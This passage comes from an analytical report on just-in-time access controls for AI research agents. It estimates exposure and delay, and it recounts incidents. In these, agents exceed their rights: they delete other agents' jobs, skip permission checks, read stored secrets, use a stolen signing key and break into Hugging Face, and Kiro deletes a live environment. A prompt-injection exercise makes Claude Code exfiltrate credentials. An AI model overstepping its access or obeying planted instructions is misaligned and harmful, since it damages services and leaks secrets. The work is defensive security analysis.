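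OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In preliminary tests, Codex's reviewing agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the people who saw the 27 June alert let the evaluation continue.

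To deal with that problem, OpenAI has a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. A laboratory should likewise suspend agents' grants after a serious alert until someone has a good reason to restore them.

### An engineer's rights at Amazon

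Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes. Kiro can act without step-by-step instructions, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. The agent apparently acted with that engineer's rights, and the usual approval did not stop it. Amazon presumably noticed because of the interruption itself, though the published accounts don't include this detail.

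Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident at the cloud division entirely false.

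Amazon and the anonymous sources cited in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* both describe a role that allowed more than it should have. Amazon says that someone had configured the role wrongly. It also accepts that AI tools were involved, but calls this a "coincidence". The length of the outage and Kiro's decision to delete the environment rest on the anonymous sources, while Amazon has an obvious interest in protecting its product.

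Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that does not make it safe for an agent to inherit the role. An engineer may hold a powerful right for years and use it only in rare emergencies, whereas an agent may treat deletion as one more way to finish the task.

The agent should have its own identity and a smaller set of rights, no matter who starts it. The two-person rule would then apply to Kiro's actions regardless of the engineer's permissions. NIST's rule that software should not run with more rights than its user would not have been enough here, because the user already had too many.

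Just-in-time access would probably have prevented the outage if deleting a live environment had required its own grant. Two people would then have had to approve the deletion. They might still have approved it, since rebuilding a faulty environment is a common repair. The request might not have shown how long customers would lose service, but someone would have had a chance to ask.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This is close to two-party authorization, but reviewing access is weaker than reviewing the action. If a colleague approves an hour of full access for a routine repair, an agent can still delete the environment in that hour. To prevent this, the grant would have to exclude deletion or require a second approval for it.

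Fault for a separate set of incidents at Amazon's online shop is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. The facts are too unclear to add much evidence, but Amazon's explanation again concerns how far an action could spread.

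### Which failures just-in-time access addresses

The table separates three kinds of failure. An agent may have standing access that it should not have, it may bypass a check on its action, or a software flaw may give it access that nobody granted. An incident can appear under more than one heading. For example, Anthropic's sub-agents both held a broad right and skipped a check.

The judgements in the table are inferences and assume that services enforce the limits outside the agent's control. The selection of cases is also biased, because each incident became known when something broke or an alarm went off, and companies choose much of what they disclose. Anthropic describes the failures in its Risk Report as only a representative sample, according to thezvi. Quiet misuse of standing access, such as copying confidential data, could be more common than these cases suggest. The cases also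 cannot show how often a working just-in-time scheme would fail.

Most of the benefit in the table comes from narrow scope. Expiry alone would have made a large difference only for the credentials that Hugging Face's users had left in public, because in the other cases the agents acted within minutes or could get new credentials.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Likely effect of just-in-time access |
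|---|---|---|
| Standing rights | Anthropic's sub-agent could delete jobs that were not its own | Prevented, if agents could cancel only their own jobs |
| Standing rights | Many OpenAI workloads shared one package-server credential | Limited; separate credentials would have hindered the first message board but not the later escape |
| Standing rights | Hugging Face users' exposed credentials still worked | Mostly prevented, if Hugging Face had made them expire quickly; a scheme at OpenAI would have made no difference |
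| Standing rights | Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets | Limited, if each credential had opened only a few |
| Standing rights | Kiro worked with an engineer's broad permissions | Probably prevented, if Kiro had held its own narrower rights |
| Request path that could be skipped | Anthropic's sub-agents ran with permission checks off | Prevented by a check in the cluster; no difference from a check in the agent's software |
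| Request path that could be skipped | Kiro's usual two-person approval did not stop the deletion | Probably prevented, if the approval had applied to the deletion itself |
| Software flaw | Flaws in the package server gave agents administrator rights and internet access | No difference; a flawed broker could make this worse |
| Software flaw | Flaws in Hugging Face's systems let agents run commands | No difference to the break-in; narrow credentials could have limited its spread |
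| Software flaw | Agents used a stolen signing key to make new credentials | No difference until OpenAI replaced the key |

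## Measuring the effect on research speed and exposure

The 2026 incidents show how agents misuse broad access, but not how much access a particular scheme removes or how much it delays research. A laboratory can estimate both from its own logs with two short formulas.

If *N* agents each receive *g* grants of a sensitive right, and each grant lasts *d* hours, their exposure in agent-hours is

exposure = *N* × *g* × *d*

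With standing access, each of the *N* agents holds the right for the whole project of *T* hours, so exposure is *N* × *T*. Just-in-time access reduces this to a fraction *g* × *d* / *T* of that total. The hours should be counted until the service stops accepting the credential, because cached credentials and calls already under way can outlast a withdrawal, as Parkinson and colleagues point out.

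The time that waiting adds, as a share of the project, is

added time = *n* × *h* × *w* × (1 − *o*) / *T*

Here *n* is the number of requests each agent makes, *h* is the share that go to a person, *w* is the average wait in hours for that person to decide, and *o* is the share of the wait that the agent fills with work the project needed anyway. The formula ignores the seconds that a rule or a reviewing model takes to decide. It also leaves out work that an agent gives up after a refusal, which the laboratory has to count separately.

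### The example project

With standing access, the twenty agents investigating the cheating model would have access to the checkpoint for 20 × 40 = 800 agent-hours. With one 2-hour grant each, they have access for 40 agent-hours, which is 95% less. Exposure of the transcripts falls from 800 agent-hours to 10, because each agent reads them for 30 minutes.

Each agent makes two requests. A model decides on the transcripts and people decide on the checkpoint, so *n* is 2 and *h* is 0.5. If people take 20 minutes to answer and the agent does nothing meanwhile, the added time is

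2 × 0.5 × ⅓ hour / 40 hours = 0.8%

If the agent asks in the evening and people answer 12 hours later, the same request adds 30%.

These figures assume that each agent needs the checkpoint once. An agent that needed ten separate 2-hour grants would have access for half the project and, at 20 minutes a request, spend 8.3% of its time waiting. Just-in-time access suits rights that agents use rarely. For a right in use most of the day, it reduces exposure only slightly and causes the most waiting.

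The average wait also doesn't show whether a few slow requests cause most of the delay. Suppose nine requests in ten take 20 minutes and one in ten waits 12 hours overnight. The average wait is then 90 minutes, which adds 3.75%, and the overnight requests account for four-fifths of the total delay. Answering daytime requests in 10 minutes instead of 20 would cut the average by 9 minutes, while having someone answer overnight requests within 20 minutes would cut it by 70.

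Waiting for access may delay the project more than it delays the average agent. If the researcher needs all twenty results before she can draw a conclusion, she has to wait for the slowest agent. If each agent has a one-in-ten chance of an overnight wait, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty is held up, and the project then takes up to 52 hours instead of 40. A laboratory should therefore record the longest waits as well as the average.

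### Reducing the wait

If an agent has 9 hours of useful work left that needs only its baseline rights, the project loses 3 hours, or 7.5% of its total time, during a 12-hour wait for access. An agent that has finished everything except the activation analysis has no useful work to do while it waits. The laboratory should also be sceptical of a high value of *o*, since an agent can easily fill the wait with unnecessary experiments.

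Asking early can remove the delay. An agent that will need the checkpoint at 9 p.m. could ask at 4 p.m., while the approvers are at work. It can't ask until it has finished the analysis script, which the approvers have to review, so it should write the script before doing its other tasks. The 2 hours should start when the agent first uses the grant. If they started at approval, the grant would expire before the agent was ready, and agents would learn to ask for longer ones.

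The laboratory can also approve the script once for all twenty agents and have a rule grant the later requests. If the first agent waits overnight and the other nineteen reach this step after the approval, the average wait is 36 minutes. The saving is much smaller if all twenty reach the step on the same evening, because they all wait for the same decision.

| Arrangement | Average idle time per agent | Added to 40 hours |
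|---|---|---|
| Every agent waits 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.8% |
| Every agent waits overnight | 12 hours | 30% |
| Every agent waits overnight but has 9 hours of other work | 3 hours | 7.5% |
| Every agent asks early enough to have an answer in time | None | 0% |
| One agent waits overnight and nineteen reuse the approval | 36 minutes | 1.5% |

A shared approval reduces safety. Suppose the script has a fault that leaks raw activations, and the reviewers have a 40% chance of missing it. With a shared approval, there is a 40% chance that all twenty agents run the faulty script. If separate reviewers checked each of the twenty requests and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would almost certainly notice the fault, and the laboratory could stop the other agents. In practice, the same two people would read the same script twenty times and probably miss the same fault, so repeating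 the review would help less than if their mistakes were unrelated.

The more serious loss is that nobody reviews each agent individually. Agent 13 may have read a web page containing an attacker's instructions since the script was approved, and a rule that only compares script versions would not detect this. A reviewing model could check each agent's recent log before the rule issues the grant, which would take seconds and restore part of what the separate reviews provided.

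Sharing the approval leaves exposure at 40 agent-hours, as long as each agent still receives its own 2-hour credential. If the laboratory instead opened the checkpoint to the whole project for one 8-hour shift, exposure would be 160 agent-hours.

### From twenty agents to 30,000

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a summary of Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A just-in-time access scheme might have to serve a similar number.

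Suppose each of the 30,000 agents makes one request every 40 hours that needs review. That is 30,000 / 40 = 750 requests an hour. At 3 minutes each, they take 2,250 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 37.5 people without a break, or 75 if two people have to sign each request. Agents also work at night and on weekends, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 employees on 40-hour weeks. Keeping 37.5 reviewers on duty would take about 158 employees.

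If only 5% of requests go to a person, the work occupies about 2 reviewers at a time, or 8 employees in all. The example project would get its checkpoint requests down to that share by having people review the script for the first agent and a rule handle the requests from the other nineteen. A laboratory could not do this if its agents all wrote different scripts.

Two reviewers could only just handle the workload, and a queue would build up whenever several requests arrived at once or some took longer than usual. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and an average review of 3 minutes, requests would wait about 22 minutes for one of two reviewers to become free. A third reviewer would cut the wait to about 1 minute, so some idle reviewer time is worth paying for. It might also improve reviewers' decisions, since a pace of 20 requests an hour encourages the approval fatigue that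 Anthropic called "a serious issue" in October, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

These estimates depend most on the assumption of one request per 40 hours. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If that figure covers the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or 1,800 in 40 hours. One request per 40 hours would then mean that only one decision in 1,800 needs review. If one in 100 needed review, the laboratory would need about 670 reviewers working at once.

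Delays from automated checks can also add up at this scale. According to Mint, Anthropic passes every action through a monitor before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The company does not say how long agents are delayed. If each check took 2 seconds and the agent did nothing meanwhile, 1,800 checks would take an hour, which is 2.5% of a 40-hour project and three times as long as one 20-minute wait for a person.

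Even the 5% scheme would require much more human review than Anthropic's monitoring does now. The company's offline monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a person. Under the assumptions above, 5% of requests would be 6,300 a week. The workloads are not directly comparable, since a flagged case may take hours to investigate and a routine request 3 minutes, but a laboratory would still need a larger review team.

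### What exposure leaves out

Cutting exposure by 95% cuts risk by 95% only if misuse is equally likely at every moment. This is roughly true for an intruder who takes over an agent at a random time and loses control of it almost immediately. With standing access, the intruder always gets the checkpoint. With a 2-hour grant in a 40-hour project, there is a 5% chance that the agent has access at that moment.

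An agent that intends to misuse the checkpoint can wait for its grant. All twenty agents receive one, so the shorter period of access gives no protection against this unless the agent's intention is temporary. It gives some protection against accidents, but an agent that deletes the wrong jobs usually does so while it has a proper reason to delete others, when it would hold the grant anyway.

Most harmful actions also take very little time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. A one-hour limit on reading the file would have made no difference. Anthropic concluded that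 the only reliable defences were blocking the outgoing message and keeping the file out of the agent's reach.

Parkinson and colleagues show the same problem in their simulation of priced access. An agent misled by planted text requests one private code repository a minute and gets eight before its budget can't cover another. It holds each for 11 to 18 minutes, a total of less than 2 hours of exposure, which is long enough to read all eight. Only the scheme's ban on dangerous combinations stops the agent from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding rights whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use. The caps on output described earlier serve the same purpose for weights.

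Exposure also misses rights that an agent doesn't hold but could get at any time. If an approver never refuses, an agent with a 2-hour grant in effect has standing access, because it can always renew the grant. A laboratory can measure this by counting the hours during which an agent could obtain a right without a person's agreement. In the example, once two people have approved the script, a rule will give any of the twenty agents access to the checkpoint at any time until the project ends. The agents hold the right for 40 agent-hours but could obtain it during almost all of the original 800.

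This is acceptable in the example because the rule allows only one script, one checkpoint and a small output, but it would be a serious problem if the rule allowed any code to run. Planted requests that should be refused can show whether an approver would ever refuse, which a low refusal rate cannot.

A laboratory can also make the count more informative by weighting each hour by the power of the right, as Parkinson and colleagues do in their pricing scheme to get what they call "authority-time". The weights are a matter of judgement, so the laboratory should publish, or at least record, the unweighted hours as well. Another improvement is to search for access that bypasses the broker, such as a token that a tool server has kept. The broker can count only what it issued, so a forgotten token would leave measured exposure at 40 agent-hours while the agents could still reach the checkpoint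 all week.

### Evidence on research speed

Neither Anthropic's published accounts nor the studies of agents' permissions by Parkinson, Yang, Davidovich and their colleagues measure how quickly research agents work when they receive rights on demand. A laboratory may have measured this without publishing the results. The public evidence concerns related questions, and most of it comes from companies that sell agents.

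Anthropic's containment article, from May 2026, makes the most direct claim that access helps. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. That level of access had since become routine, and Anthropic said its developers were "more productive for it". It gave no figure and did not explain how it knew this. The claim also compares broad access with narrow access, and temporary grants can provide broad access too. It is a good reason to give agents the rights they need, but weak evidence that they need to hold those rights all the time.

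Sandboxing can reduce *n*, the number of requests. According to the same article, permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could write inside its workspace but had no network access by default. At that rate, an agent that would have stopped 50 times would stop 8 times. If the average wait stayed the same, the added time would also fall by 84%, though Anthropic does not report how much time users saved. The result suggests that a laboratory can reduce waiting more by containing its agents well from the start than by speeding up approvals.

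The *Permission Denied* experiment measured the effect of lacking rights, not of waiting for them. But it suggests that wrongly refusing a request could waste more time than approving it slowly, because an agent that lacks a right may spend hours on attempts that can't succeed.

Figures for a laboratory's overall speed do not help much in measuring the effect of access limits. In November 2026 the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). During that year Anthropic gave its agents broader access and cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and customer data. Evidently the cuts did not prevent the acceleration, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they slowed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration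 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

As agents get faster, human delays take up a larger share of a project's time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts account for more of the total time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and access approvals could become one too. If agents did the example project in 10 hours instead of 40 and people answered no faster, a 20-minute wait would add 3.3%, and an overnight wait would more than double the length of the project. A scheme that seems to slow research only slightly this year may need fewer human decisions next year to keep the slowdown as small.

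Based on these figures, waiting for approval of a rare request delays research slightly during the day, but much more on a night when no approver is available. We can still only guess how often research agents need a right that nobody foresaw, and how much work they lose when an approver wrongly refuses it.

### An experiment to measure both

Parkinson and colleagues propose an experiment on existing benchmarks that would compare agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to use little of it, visible prices for it, and visible prices with an enforced budget. The experiment would measure authority-time as well as completed tasks. It would leave out human approvers and research work, which account for most of the uncertainty about delay. They have not yet reported results.

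A laboratory could fill that gap by giving the same research tasks to agents under three arrangements: standing access, grants that a rule approves, and grants that people approve. Each task would run once under each arrangement, each time with a fresh copy of the same model that has no notes from the other runs. The computing budget would stay the same, and so would the instructions, except for the description of how to get access.

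Some tasks could follow CORE-Bench, a benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Current models have nearly reached the top score, so an agent that fails when it must fill in a request form to get the data has probably failed because of the form. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real research, so the rest of the tasks should come from the laboratory's own finished projects, where researchers know the answer and which rights the work required. At least half of these should involve a need for access that appears only partway through, since fixed rules are most likely to fail in such cases.

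The experiment should replace sensitive assets with stand-ins, such as a small public model for the secret checkpoint and invented transcripts for users' conversations, so that a wrong approval leaks nothing. The agents may notice the substitution and behave more carelessly than they would with real assets, so the experiment would measure delay more reliably than it would measure how agents treat secrets.

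In the human arrangement, the approvers should be the people who would do the job in practice, working their normal hours alongside their other duties. A team that only waits for requests would make the scheme look much faster than it is. The log should record when each request arrives, when someone opens it and when they decide, to show whether delays come from the queue, which more reviewers could shorten, or from the review itself, which a better form could shorten.

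The main measure is the time from the start of a task to a correct result. The laboratory should take this from logs rather than ask researchers how much time they lost, because METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Graders should not know which arrangement produced a result. The comparison has to include failed tasks, because an agent that gives up after an hour would otherwise look fast. The laboratory should also record exposure for each right, the minutes people spent on reviews, and any attempt to get access by another route.

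The size of the experiment depends on how much two runs of the same task differ by chance. If the difference in time typically varies by 30% (one standard deviation), the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference of *D* per cent, with the usual 80% chance of success, is about

7.8 × (30 / *D*)²

Detecting a 10% slowdown takes about 70 tasks, and detecting a 5% slowdown takes about 280. Detecting the 0.8% slowdown from a single 20-minute wait would take more than 10,000. The laboratory should calculate the effect of short waits from the log and use the experiment for larger effects that the formula leaves out, such as failed tasks and abandoned lines of research.

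The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked on a safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, running 70 tasks of 40 hours under each of three arrangements would cost roughly $190,000. Tasks of 8 hours would cost roughly $38,000, but agents would have less chance to discover an unexpected need.

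Measuring wrong decisions requires a separate, longer test. The 70 tasks might produce 140 genuine requests in the human arrangement. If one request in twenty is a planted improper one, the approvers would see only about 7, too few to estimate how many they miss, and planting more would make them more suspicious. The laboratory could instead mix 100 planted requests with 1,900 genuine ones from earlier projects and spread them over several months. At 3 minutes each, one approver would need 100 hours to review them all. The laboratory should also run the same 2,000 requests through the rule, then have researchers who know each project decide which refusals were wrong.

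Agents with standing access make no requests to judge, so errors under that arrangement have to be identified from the agents' actions. The same software should search the logs of all three arrangements for actions outside the assigned task, such as opening a checkpoint that the task did not need. If agents with standing access rarely do this, the reduction in exposure protects mainly against intruders and accidents. If they do it often, the laboratory can compare how many of those actions a rule and a person would have stopped, and how much delay each caused.
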